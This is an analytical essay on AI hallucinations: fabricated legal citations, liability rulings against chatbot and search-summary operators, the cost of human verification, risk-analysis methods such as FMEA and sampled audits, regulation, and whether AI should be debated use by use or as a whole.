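Charlotin's database covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It leaves out cases where this was only alleged, with a few exceptions that he describes as a judgment call. It is not meant to cover every false citation or every use of AI in court. In the newest count, the company Vaquill AI checked the database on 12 October 2026 and found 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American. The last column of the table gives the average number of cases added per day since the previous count.

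| Date of count | Cases | Added per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | | eDiscovery Today |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 | eDiscovery Today |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 | Charlotin |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 | Vaquill AI |

The total has grown almost fifteenfold in sixteen months, but Charlotin has added cases at a steady rate of about five a day since December 2025. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) was therefore right about 2025, though the acceleration does not seem to have continued. The article considers whether people have simply become better at finding cases, and objects that they would then have found more old ones too. This objection is fair but not decisive, because judges who now look up suspicious citations have little reason to reread filings from 2023.

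These figures can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings were written with AI and the database can't include invented citations that no one noticed. Readers also send in cases, so countries where the database is well known are probably overrepresented. When the database had 1,600 entries, 70% were from the United States and only 59 were from Britain. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 cases for the United Kingdom in October 2026, but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

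Many of the people responsible for these errors are not lawyers. A Guardian report quoted in guestposter's *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) attributes most of the year's British incidents to people representing themselves, often in employment tribunals. They may lack both the training to recognise a doubtful case and a subscription to a legal database. But the same report also describes a senior crown prosecutor who cited a non-existent case to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI response to an internet search. If so, she may have found it while looking for sources, not while using a chatbot to draft text.

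### Deloitte's refund in Australia

Consultants have made the same mistake. Deloitte Australia charged the Australian government about A$440,000 for a report on a computer system that penalises welfare recipients. After the government published the report in 2025, Chris Rudge, a legal researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a colleague of his with a book he had never heard of, which did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

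In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee, the Associated Press reported. Deloitte disclosed in the corrected version that it had used GPT-4o, and the reference list shrank from 141 entries to 127. The department said the recommendations had not changed. That may be true, but a client pays for evidence as well as conclusions, and a reader of the first version could not have traced some of that evidence. The report had passed through a large firm and a government department before an outside specialist, who happened to know his colleague's work, found the problem.

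### Who is liable when review fails

A lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it, and Deloitte had a contract with its client. It is less obvious who is responsible when a company's chatbot gives the public a false answer that no employee has read.

The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares just after his grandmother died. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot also linked to a page with the correct rule, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused to pay, and a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

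Air Canada had suggested that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the company's website and that the company was responsible for everything on it. It also saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the website against another. The decision doesn't bind other courts. The chatbot may not have run on a language model, since the airline gave the tribunal no information about how it worked, but the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on that.

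A German court applied a similar idea to a search engine. On 28 May 2026, the Munich regional court (LG München I, 2026) issued an interim injunction against Google over its AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Someone who searched for a publisher's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, got a summary that began with "yes" and linked the publisher to subscription traps and unrelated companies. The first source shown for this was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

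Under German case law, a search engine generally has to act on unlawful content from other websites only after someone reports an obvious violation. Google argued that this rule should apply to the summaries too. The court disagreed for several connected reasons:

- The summary had its own wording and structure, and made statements that appeared on none of the linked pages. It was therefore Google's own content.
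- Google controls the algorithms and could compare a summary with the pages it is based on. It cannot check every page on the web in the same way.
- People can use the internet without AI Overviews, so the special protection for search engines is unnecessary here.
- The publisher could not sue the linked websites over a claim they had never made. Without liability for Google, it might have had no remedy.

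Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court accepted that this might be true, but held that users being able to disprove a statement through further research does not excuse whoever made it. It compared the summary to a newspaper headline that many people read without going on to the article. It added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

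A company that advertises quick answers can hardly count review by the user as a safeguard, because that would rely on customers to spend the time they saved checking the answers.

The ruling orders Google to stop making the statements or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, but it awards no damages. It also leaves some doubt about whether Google must act before anyone complains. The judges suggested that a duty to examine a particular statement might arise only after a warning, and noted that the publisher had warned Google by email and through its online form. Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google had announced an appeal and described the errors in the case as specific and narrow. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, points out that the court applied an unusual theory of liability to an ordinary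 false statement, so a higher court could well rule differently.

A Hamburg court had already issued an injunction against Google on 29 September 2025 over a summary that claimed, without evidence, that customers had harshly criticised a business. etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026) reports that this court also treated the summary as Google's own. However, it held Google liable only for failing to react once the business had shown that the statement was false. Under both rulings, the practical advice for a person or company named in a false summary is to send a specific complaint with evidence and keep a copy.

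### When checking takes longer than the work

Suppose a task would take w minutes without a model. With a model, the total time is

T = d + k(c + b · r)

where d is the time needed to obtain a draft, k is the number of claims to check, c is the time to check one claim, b is the share of claims that are wrong, and r is the time to repair a wrong one. The model saves time only if T is less than w.

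A lawyer working alone might need six hours (360 minutes) to write a brief with 20 citations. If a language model's draft takes 30 minutes to produce, each citation takes 10 minutes to check, and two citations are wrong and take 40 minutes each to replace, the total is 30 + 20 × (10 + 0.1 × 40), or 310 minutes, which saves the lawyer 50 minutes. If each check takes 15 minutes, the total rises to 410 and the lawyer loses 50 minutes. The break-even point is 12.5 minutes per check. Filing the draft unchecked would take only 30 minutes, so the lawyer has a strong temptation to skip the checks.

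A more accurate model that got 1% of the citations wrong instead of 10% would cut the total time only from 310 to 238 minutes. Checking would still take 200 minutes, because the lawyer wouldn't know which citations were safe to skip.

How much time a model saves once its output has been checked depends heavily on the task. If someone has forgotten the title of a film, they can confirm a model's suggestion in seconds, while finding the title themselves might have taken an hour. Summaries save much less time because they are harder to check for omissions. A reviewer can compare each sentence with the document fairly quickly, but can only discover what the summary left out by reading the document, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

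People are also poor judges of the time they save. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial in 2025 with 16 experienced software developers and 246 programming tasks. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools from early that year, but afterwards believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. Checking and correcting the model's code was one of several likely causes of the slowdown. METR's later data suggested that AI did save time, but METR considered them unreliable because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI. To find out whether review is worthwhile, an organisation should time it rather than ask the staff.

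### Helping the reviewer

The easiest improvement is to show the supporting passage beside each claim. In the first example above, if this cuts each check from 10 minutes to 4, the total falls from 310 minutes to 190. A link alone helps less because readers may take its presence as proof; the Munich summary also had links. The passage should be long enough to include any exception in the next sentence, and ordinary software should copy it from the source, as with quotations.

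Software can also mark claims it rates as doubtful. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, where participants used a language model to research products. Those who saw colours marking information with lower model confidence noticed wrong information much more often and made better decisions. The participants were members of the public doing a simple task, so the effect on professionals could be smaller.

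Reviewers may then overlook errors in unmarked claims. In the earlier example of a probe applied to 100 names, a reviewer who looked up only the marked names would check fewer than 25 but miss six of the 20 invented ones. That may be acceptable for a list of suggested reading, but not for a court filing, where the reviewer should check every citation and use the marks only to decide which to check first.

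Sampled audits measure how well the whole process works. A second person takes a random selection of documents that have already passed review and checks every claim in them. If each document has a probability e of containing an error, the chance of finding at least one faulty document in a sample of n is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If 1% of documents contain errors, a sample of 50 has only a 39% chance of including a faulty one, while a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. A clean sample of 50 is therefore weak evidence that the other documents are free of errors. An audit doesn't correct errors outside the sample, but it can show that a reviewer needs more time or that a new version of the model makes more errors.

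An organisation can also plant errors to test its reviewers, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans. Suppose a manager plants 20 false claims over a month, and the reviewer catches 15 of them (75%) along with 30 real errors. If real errors are equally easy to catch, there were about 30 / 0.75 = 40 of them, and the reviewer missed about ten. With only 20 planted errors, this estimate is rough, and the true total could plausibly be between 33 and 59.

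Planted errors have to resemble real ones. Citing a real case for something it didn't decide tests whether the reviewer opened the case, whereas a misspelt name tests proofreading. Knowing that some errors are planted also gives reviewers a reason to keep doubting the text, even when the model is usually right. The manager needs a record of every planted error and software that stops the document from going out until someone has removed them all.

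## Risk analysis: deciding how much protection a use needs

All the safeguards described so far cost money, including planting errors and auditing samples. A hospital may need most of them, but they would probably be a waste of money for a shop that uses a model to write product descriptions. Risk analysis helps an organisation decide how much protection a use needs by comparing the harm that errors could do with the cost of preventing it. The expected harm that remains with all the safeguards in place is called the residual risk.

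### The steps of an analysis

Suppose a clinic is thinking of buying an AI scribe. Its analysis could go as follows:

1. List the ways a note can be wrong. It might record a symptom nobody mentioned, lose a "not", or leave out an allergy. An omission isn't a hallucination, but it can harm the patient just as much.
2. Trace each error to a harm. A missing allergy does no damage until someone relies on the note to prescribe a drug. Writing out this chain also shows who could still break it, such as a pharmacist with a separate allergy record.
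3. Rate how severe each harm would be, how often the error is likely to occur, and how likely someone is to notice it in time.
4. Choose safeguards for the errors that matter most.
5. Estimate the residual risk.
6. Decide whether to use the scribe, restrict it to simpler consultations or do without it. The notes that doctors write now also contain errors, so the comparison should be with those, not with perfect notes.
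7. Monitor the results, and repeat the analysis when something changes.

The likelihood in step 3 should come from tests of the clinic's own use, because published hallucination rates vary widely. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6%. Rates also depend on the system's design. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026) tested six language models on stroke treatment advice and found an average hallucination rate of 33.6% when a model worked alone and 20.6% when several agents worked together.

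### Failure mode and effects analysis

Much of this procedure comes from failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineering practice that the American military set out in 1949 and carmakers later adopted. A failure mode is a way in which something can fail, such as a valve that sticks open. In the traditional version, a team rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D). A detection rating of 10 means that nobody is likely to notice the failure in time. The team then multiplies the ratings to get a risk priority number,

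RPN = S × O × D

and deals with the highest numbers first. The ratings below are hypothetical.

| Error in a draft note | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omits a penicillin allergy | 10 | 2 | 8 | 160 |
| Gives the patient the wrong job title | 2 | 7 | 6 | 84 |
| Says to stop a heart drug that the doctor continued | 9 | 2 | 4 | 72 |

The wrong job title ranks above the heart drug error, which can't be the right priority. Multiplying the ratings causes the problem, because they only put failures in order. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 2 but not five times as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. A small change in one rating can also reverse the ranking. If the team rated detection of the heart drug error at 5 instead of 4, its number would rise to 90 and it would rank above the wrong job title.

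Engineers have long known about this problem. In 2019 the American and German car industry associations replaced the product in their joint handbook with a table that gives the most weight to severity. A clinic could use a simpler rule and first examine every error with a severity of 9 or 10. Listing the failures is still useful because it makes the team consider errors that a single accuracy score would hide.

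### The same error rate in two uses

Multiplication does make sense for real probabilities and sums of money. If N is the number of outputs, e the share that are wrong, d the share of errors that the safeguards catch and L the average loss from an error that gets through, then

residual risk = N · e · (1 − d) · L

Suppose a shop uses a model to write 10,000 product descriptions, and a bank uses one to copy the terms of 10,000 loans into contracts. In both cases, 1% of the outputs are wrong and the safeguards catch 80% of the errors, so 20 of the 100 errors get through. If each uncaught error costs the shop $5 for a returned item, its expected loss is $100. If each one costs the bank $50,000, its expected loss is $1 million.

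Suppose each could also pay someone $1 per output to read everything, and that this person would catch 18 of the remaining 20 errors. The reading would cost each business $10,000, and would save the shop $90 and the bank $900,000. The extra check is worth paying for once an error costs more than about $556, which is $10,000 divided by 18. The shop's existing safeguards, which catch 80 errors, are worth only $400, or 4 cents per description.

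So whether a model is safe enough to use depends on more than its hallucination rate, because the shop could tolerate a far higher rate than the bank could.

The average loss also doesn't show how large a single loss can be. If 19 of the bank's 20 errors cost nothing and one costs $1 million, the average is still $50,000 per error. A large bank could absorb the $1 million loss, but it might bankrupt a small lender, so the lender should consider the worst plausible loss as well as the average.

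### Checks that miss the same errors

Organisations often add a second check and assume that the misses multiply. If each of two checks misses 10% of errors, both would miss only 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. That is true only if the checks fail independently. The general formula is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) · P(second misses | first misses)

If the second check misses everything the first one missed, the last term is 1 and 10% of errors get through. If it misses half of those errors, 5% get through. For the bank's 100 errors, 1% means one bad contract, or $50,000, and 10% means ten, or $500,000.

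Checks tend to fail together when they rely on the same thing, such as similar training text or one outdated document collection. Human review isn't fully independent either, because automation bias may lead people to read less carefully once software has approved a draft.

A team can measure how much two checks' misses overlap by planting errors. Suppose it plants 200, and each check misses 20. If the checks are independent, about two errors should get past both. If 12 do, the pair misses 6%, six times the rate expected from independent checks. The team would then do better to replace one check with a different kind, such as a program that recalculates the figures, than to add a third of the same kind.

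### A clinical framework tested on 450 notes

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of analysis to consultation notes. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, which sells an AI scribe. They tested a 2023 version of GPT-4 in 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures. Each experiment covered 25 consultations, mostly mock ones in primary care.

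Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error counted as "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Sentences checked | Errors | Rate | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 12,999 in the notes | 191 | 1.47% | 84 (44%) |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 | 3.45% | 286 (17%) |

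Asgari and colleagues found more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations in the notes, although they emphasise that a given hallucination was more likely to be major than a given omission. A clinic that tested only for hallucination would have missed more than three quarters of the major errors.

About 43% of the hallucinations were inventions, and about 30% were negations of something true. The researchers found the negations most worrying because they mostly appeared in the treatment plan and contradicted what was said in the consultation. A colleague who has only the note can't tell whether it is right.

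The researchers then rated the risk of the major errors on a grid, as manufacturers do for medical devices. The grid combines the severity of the harm, in five levels from minor upset to the death of several patients, with its likelihood, from "very low" (under 1%) to "very high" (over 90%). The grid avoids multiplying ranks, but its lowest likelihood band is very wide. An error in 0.9% of notes counts as "very low", although it would affect 90 of 10,000 patients.

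Changing the prompt had large effects in both directions. Each row of this table covers 25 notes.

| Experiment | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| 8: structured prompt with detailed style rules | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| 5: list the facts first, then write the note | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| 6: fill in a form | 4 at most | 61 | 130 |
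| 11: fill in a form, with detailed rules | 2 | 0 | 54 |

The better prompts told the model to include important negatives, such as "no fever", and to list each drug with its dose and frequency. The prompt in Experiment 8 also let it write "unknown" for the status of a condition. Major hallucinations fell from four to one, which could easily be chance. Major omissions fell from 61 to none, which is too large a drop to be chance.

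In Experiment 5, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 when the facts were extracted before writing, so even a precaution that sounds sensible needs to be tested.

The improvements may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers kept revising prompts and testing them on the same kind of consultation. They also claim error rates below those of human note-takers, based partly on figures from an earlier study. In their own comparison, clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. The result is mixed, because many of the serious errors were omissions.

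### A bank's framework and EY's error limits

Pesaranghader and Li, who work at the Canadian bank CIBC, sort errors by cause instead of severity. Their example is a system that extracts data from loan applications and contracts. It has three tiers:

- The model tier deals with errors in the model's own behaviour, such as an invented borrower's name. The remedies include adjusting its confidence scores and comparing several answers.
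- The context tier deals with unclear instructions. If the prompt doesn't explain how a document is laid out, the model may extract a plausible but irrelevant figure, and the remedy is a better prompt.
- The data tier deals with missing or outdated information. The system checks a client number against a database, for instance, and retrieves documents if the number doesn't exist.

After each repair, the system repeats the test that found the error. If the error remains, the system sends it to another tier or to a person. Sorting errors by cause saves effort, since retraining a model is a poor way to fix an outdated interest rate. But the framework doesn't rate severity, so it gives the bank no basis for fixing a wrong loan amount before a misspelt street name. It would work better with a severity scale like the clinical one.

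Pesaranghader and Li list fewer hallucinations among the benefits of their system, but they give no measurements. They also recommend summarising long documents in pieces and extracting the figures from the combined summary. This may work well, but it resembles the intermediate step that made the clinical notes worse, so a bank should test it on its own documents first.

EY, a large accounting and consulting firm, goes further towards setting limits. *Managing hallucination risk in LLM deployments at the EY organization*, by Shoeibi, DeGange and colleagues, proposes a different standard for each line of business.

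| Service | Unsupported claims per 1,000 outputs | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Fewer than 1 | Sources on at least 98% of outputs, corrections within 24 hours |
| Tax | At most 5 | Human review of flagged outputs within 12 hours, calibration error below 2% |
| Consulting | At most 10 | Sources on at least 90% of outputs |

Varying the limit by use is the right idea, but the paper labels these figures hypothetical and reports no error rates from EY's actual systems, so they show only what EY might aim for. The audit limit would also be hard to verify, since being 95% confident that the rate is below 1 per 1,000 would require checking roughly 3,000 outputs and finding no errors.

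The limits give every claim the same weight, so an invented tax rule and a wrong office address each count as one error. They also measure whether an output has a source, not whether the source supports it. The paper itself cites a mathematics paper on Hardy-Sobolev spaces for a statement about knowledge graphs, and its reference for the EU's AI Act gives the wrong regulation number. These may be ordinary numbering and copying mistakes, but they would pass the paper's rule, "if it isn't sourced, it isn't shipped", because it only requires a citation.

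Shoeibi and colleagues propose sending outputs that fail automatic checks to a person, but they acknowledge that human verification doesn't scale to a whole enterprise and would make it mandatory only for high-stakes uses. This is reasonable, but it depends on sorting uses by risk correctly at the start, because a use wrongly classed as low-risk may get no human review.

### What NIST and the EU require

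The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its Generative AI Profile, a voluntary guide for organisations, in July 2024. It lists more than 200 suggested actions for 12 risks, including hallucination, which NIST calls "confabulation".

The profile recommends that organisations check the sources and citations in a system's outputs before release and during later monitoring. It also advises against judging a system from narrow tests or anecdotes. It doesn't set a maximum error rate, which makes sense for a guide that covers uses from shops to hospitals. Its weakness is that an organisation can follow it loosely, or ignore it, without breaking any law.

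The EU's AI Act is binding and imposes special duties on "high-risk" systems, a category that depends mainly on what a system is for. Examples include systems that select job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or mark exams. A general chatbot doesn't count as high-risk merely because it hallucinates a lot.

The provider of a high-risk system must make it accurate enough for its purpose and keep it performing consistently throughout its life. The instructions must state the system's level of accuracy and how the provider measured it. The provider must also manage risks continuously, judge the remaining risk acceptable, and monitor the system after it goes on sale.

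"Appropriate" is vague, so a provider could pick whichever metric gives the lowest hallucination rate. Stating the metric at least lets a buyer see which one the provider chose.

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. A clinic or bank that buys a system before the duties apply can still ask for the same information in its contract.

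### Monitoring after release

Tests before release can't cover every question users will ask. Shoeibi and colleagues suggest tracking the number of hallucinations per 1,000 outputs, the time taken to correct them, the share of outputs with sources and how often the system abstains. A sudden fall in abstentions could mean that the model has improved or that it has started guessing.

Complaints are useful but incomplete, because users can't report errors they don't notice. An organisation therefore also needs regular audits of outputs that nobody has complained about, with a rule for when to act. In the bank's example, 20 errors in 10,000 outputs get through, or 0.2%. If the bank audits 500 finished contracts a month, it should find about one error a month. At that error rate, it would find five or more in fewer than one month in 200, so finding that many would be a good reason to stop and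 investigate.

A monthly audit of this size is too small to reveal modest changes. If the error rate doubled, the bank would find five or more errors in only about one month in 20. It should therefore also add up the results over a longer period. Over a year, it would expect 12 errors at the old rate and 24 at the new one, a difference that is much easier to detect.

EY's incident template has fields for a description of the error, the people and systems affected, the root cause and the action taken. After recording a serious error, the bank needs to find earlier outputs with the same fault, because a model that misread one type of contract in March may have misread every contract of that type since January.

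An update to the model can invalidate all earlier measurements. The clinical experiments show how sensitive the results are, since changing the procedure while keeping the same model multiplied major hallucinations by six. One precaution is to stay on a fixed version for as long as the supplier offers it, and to rerun the tests before switching. Changes to the prompt or the document collection also warrant rerunning the tests.

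Such a test needn't be expensive. Asgari and colleagues paid their reviewers £5 per note. If both reviewers received that amount, one 25-note experiment cost about £250 in fees, plus the senior clinicians' time. A test this small would catch a change like the one in experiment 5, but not a slight deterioration.

### Rare harms and self-interested ratings

The most serious harms are usually the hardest to estimate, because they may never appear in a test. Experiment 11 had no major omissions in 25 notes, but the true share of notes with one could still be as high as 11%. In general, if a given kind of error never occurs in n outputs, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. So an estimate of "one in a million" for a fatal mistake is often little better than a guess.

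The analysis can still be useful if the organisation asks how rare the harm would have to be. Suppose a tool saves $20 per output but could cause a loss of $10 million. It saves money overall only if that loss happens less than once in 500,000 outputs. Showing this would take about 1.5 million outputs without a failure, which is more than an ordinary test can cover. If limiting the tool's permissions reduces the largest possible loss to $10,000, the break-even rate rises to one in 500, which a test of 1,500 outputs without a failure could support. Where nobody can limit a catastrophic loss in this way, it is often sensible not to use the tool for that task.

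Another objection is that organisations rate their own risks. A company that wants to sell or use a system has an interest in calling its errors minor, and the ratings leave much room for judgment. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries* (2026), a study in Nigeria, found that evaluators agreed less about the safety of health advice than about its other qualities. Their agreement on safety was only 0.44 to 0.50 on a multi-rater kappa. If raters with no product to sell differ this much, a supplier could choose the lower risk rating without being obviously dishonest.

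In the clinical study, two Tortus employees scored the harm that errors could do. A brochure reprinting the article by Asgari and colleagues promotes the framework to hospitals as "real-time safety assurance". This is a clear conflict of interest, but the study published its scale, prompts and error counts, so others can at least challenge them. Most researchers have done less. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation found only one that analysed risks to patients and two that tested a system on data from elsewhere.

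Using outside assessors is better than asking companies to be more objective. EY recommends periodic independent reviews, and a hospital could have its own doctors rate a sample of errors before they see the supplier's ratings.

A company may also count only the losses it pays for itself. Suppose each of the bank's 20 undetected errors costs a customer $50,000, but only one customer in ten notices and obtains compensation. The bank's own expected loss is $100,000, while the total harm is still $1 million. A $300,000 safeguard that prevents most of the errors would cost the bank more than it saves the bank, but it would prevent more harm overall than it costs. Liability corrects this only when the people affected discover the error and have the means to complain, so the analysis should include their losses from the start.

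It also helps to ask those people. EY's template for assigning responsibility lists only people inside the organisation as those to consult about each type of control. "Stakeholders" appear once, among those informed about evaluations. Consulting patients or customers takes time, and they may not be able to estimate how likely an error is, but they often know more about its consequences. A doctor might rate a false record of heavy drinking as minor because it wouldn't change the treatment, while the patient might point out that an insurer will read the same note.

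## Whether to debate AI issue by issue or as a whole

A clinic that analyses the risks of an AI scribe judges one use of one product. Public arguments about AI are often much broader, such as whether it is good for the world or whether anyone should trust a language model at all. Some writers consider these questions too vague to answer and prefer to debate particular uses and faults. Others think that judging each use separately misses the most important harms.

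### The case for particular issues

In *AI Snake Oil*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a world in which "vehicle" is the only word for all transport. People there argue furiously about whether vehicles are bad for the environment, and nobody notices that one side means bicycles and the other means lorries. Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "AI" causes the same confusion. A chatbot has almost nothing in common with a program that predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan, so the failures of one are poor evidence about the other.

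Even a claim about a single product can be too general. The healthcare software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and claimed it was about 83% accurate. Hundreds of hospitals used it, mostly without testing it on their own patients. Years later, one hospital system tested it and found much lower accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that an accuracy figure means nothing unless the buyer knows what data it came from.

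In a 2025 blog post, Andy Masley says people often confuse the claim that chatbots are useful in some cases with the claim that they are good overall. When he defended the first, readers assumed he believed the second. He compares chatbots with TikTok, which he thinks the world would be better without, but he also thinks it would be silly to call it useless to the people who enjoy it.

Masley uses hallucination as his example of a reasonable case against chatbots. They give many false answers and ordinary people think they can rely on them, so people may end up with more false information than they would get from traditional sources. Someone can believe all of this and still accept that Masley benefits when he has a chatbot sort a list, or when he asks it for sources and checks them. A single good use is enough to disprove the claim that chatbots are useless, but not the claim that they are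 bad overall.

Critics who ignore this difference may lose their audience. The programmer Willison (2023) quotes Danilo Campos's warning that calling AI useless "destroys all credibility" with people whose own experience contradicts it, and harms criticism of AI in general. Enthusiasts could plausibly lose credibility in the same way, though this is a guess. A lawyer who hears that hallucination is solved and then finds an invented case in a draft has a reason to doubt the next claim of progress, even if it is true.

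### Agreeing on cases without agreeing on principles

An older argument also supports starting with cases. In the 1970s an American national commission drew up rules for research on human subjects. Albert Jonsen was a member, and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin worked for it. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), they recall that the commissioners, despite their widely different religious and philosophical views, usually agreed on whether a particular kind of experiment was acceptable but disagreed much more about why.

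People can agree on an outcome without settling the theory behind it, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. This suits disputes that can't be resolved soon but require action in the meantime. For example, the countries that adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights could endorse a list of rights without agreeing on where rights come from.

AI policy is similarly divided between people who worry mainly about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and people who worry mainly about far more capable future systems. They could still support the same measures without deciding who is right. Suppose a legislature considers a law requiring companies to publish a hallucination rate for each main use of their products. One supporter wants to protect consumers. Another fears that future systems will deceive their developers, and wants outside testing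 to become routine. A third thinks chatbots do more harm than good and expects the figures to prove it.

Such an agreement may not last. Once the figures are published, the third supporter may call for a ban that the other two oppose. The agreement also covers only the people who took part. If eleven commissioners agree on a rule for research on prisoners, that does not show that prisoners would accept it.

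People can also agree on a broad aim and disagree about cases, the reverse of what Jonsen and Toulmin saw. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for such an aim in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a paper for RAND, an American research organisation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Predd and colleagues argue that humanity can benefit from AI only if people keep meaningful control over their lives alongside it, and if rival powers are stable enough for anyone to build the institutions this requires. They hope this shared aim will turn a polarized debate into work on concrete strategies.

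Yuan (2026), in a summary for Chinese readers under the same title, highlights the claim that the United States and China both want to avoid futures in which they lose their "capacity for self-determination". That is probably true, but each government could conclude that the way to keep this capacity is to build powerful AI before the other does. The shared aim is therefore a reason to negotiate, but it doesn't settle how fast anyone should develop AI.

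### The case for general verdicts

Some costs belong to no single use. Let bᵢ be the benefit of use i minus the harm it does, and let C be the costs that all the uses share, such as training the model and powering the data centres. The value of the whole is then

V = Σ bᵢ − C

Suppose AI has ten uses, each worth 5 units after subtracting its own harms, and the ten together also cause 60 units of shared harms. Someone who examined the uses one at a time would approve all ten, but the total is 50 − 60 = −10, so the world would be slightly worse off.

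Small harms can also add up. If chatbots answered a billion factual questions a day and got 1% wrong, they would give ten million false answers a day. Most would do too little damage to show up in a risk analysis. But people would copy some of them into articles and web pages, where other chatbots could retrieve them as evidence. A shop or clinic has little reason to include this harm in its own analysis, because almost all of it falls on other people.

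Some decisions also concern AI as a whole. *Nvidia CEO Huang* (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, 2026) reported in February that Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft could spend $660 billion that year, much of it on chips for AI. The same data centre can produce medical summaries and fake product reviews, so anyone deciding whether to fund, tax or ban it has to judge the mixture of uses. Judging the mixture well still requires estimates for the main uses, because nobody can calculate V in the formula above without the values of bᵢ.

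Fixing one fault can also divert attention from whether a system should exist. Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum made this argument about bias in *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2018). If a facial recognition system makes more mistakes with dark-skinned faces, engineers can improve it until it recognises everyone equally well. The police then have a better tool for watching everyone, and the public may never have discussed whether the police should have it. The same could happen with hallucination. An employer might use a language model to read its staff's messages and report on each person's loyalty. Removing every false statement from the reports would protect some people from unfair accusations, but it would make the surveillance more effective.

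This is a good reason to ask whether a system should exist before asking how to improve it. It is a weaker reason to judge AI as a whole, since whether an employer should monitor its staff's loyalty is quite a specific question.

A reader commenting under Masley's post adds that companies invite people to use chatbots for anything that involves language, and that their chief executives rarely describe the technology as useful for only a few tasks. Critics may therefore make sweeping claims partly in response to sweeping advertisements. Arguing use by use is also harder for critics than for companies, because a careful study of a single use may take a year, while a company can release a product for a thousand uses in a day.

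### Bender's objection to the term and to the project

The linguist Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the umbrella term "AI" as firmly as Narayanan and Kapoor do. The systems it covers include programs that predict protein shapes, play Go, translate, match photographs of faces and generate text. She argues that these are separate systems with different purposes, and that the shared name helps people sell them because a fluent chatbot makes unrelated products look intelligent too.

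Yet Bender goes on to judge AI as a whole. She describes it as a way to hide and devalue human labour, shift accountability and centralise power, and as an ideology of "oppression and control". This is consistent, because she is judging an idea and how institutions use it. In September 2025, for example, Albania's prime minister announced that a chatbot called Diella would count as a cabinet minister and decide on public contracts. Bender objects that elected people would be avoiding judgments they have a duty to make, which would still be true if the chatbot hallucinated less.

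Bender also describes Ali Alkhatib's criticism of Narayanan and Kapoor, who try to define AI partly by technical features, such as whether a system learned its behaviour from examples. Alkhatib thinks this approach misses how organisations use such systems to take authority away from the people affected. The two sides disagree partly because Narayanan and Kapoor mainly want to know whether a product works, while Bender and Alkhatib want to know who gains power when people believe it does.

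Her general verdict is strongest where the harm is shared. Much of the low-paid data labelling and much of the demand for electricity come from building large models, whatever people later use them for. Her verdict is weaker where she moves between technologies. Her examples include online advertising, child welfare screening and facial recognition, and if these are as unrelated as she argues, the harm done by one is not by itself evidence against another. A common motive or business model could connect them, but someone would have to show this in each case.

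Narayanan and Kapoor also make some fairly general judgments. They are deeply sceptical of programs that predict what individual people will do, and broadly positive about the long-term future of generative AI. Such general judgments seem reasonable when the members of a group share the feature that causes the problem. For example, all language models without a search tool are unable to know this morning's news for the same reason.

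### Whether explaining a policy moderates opinions

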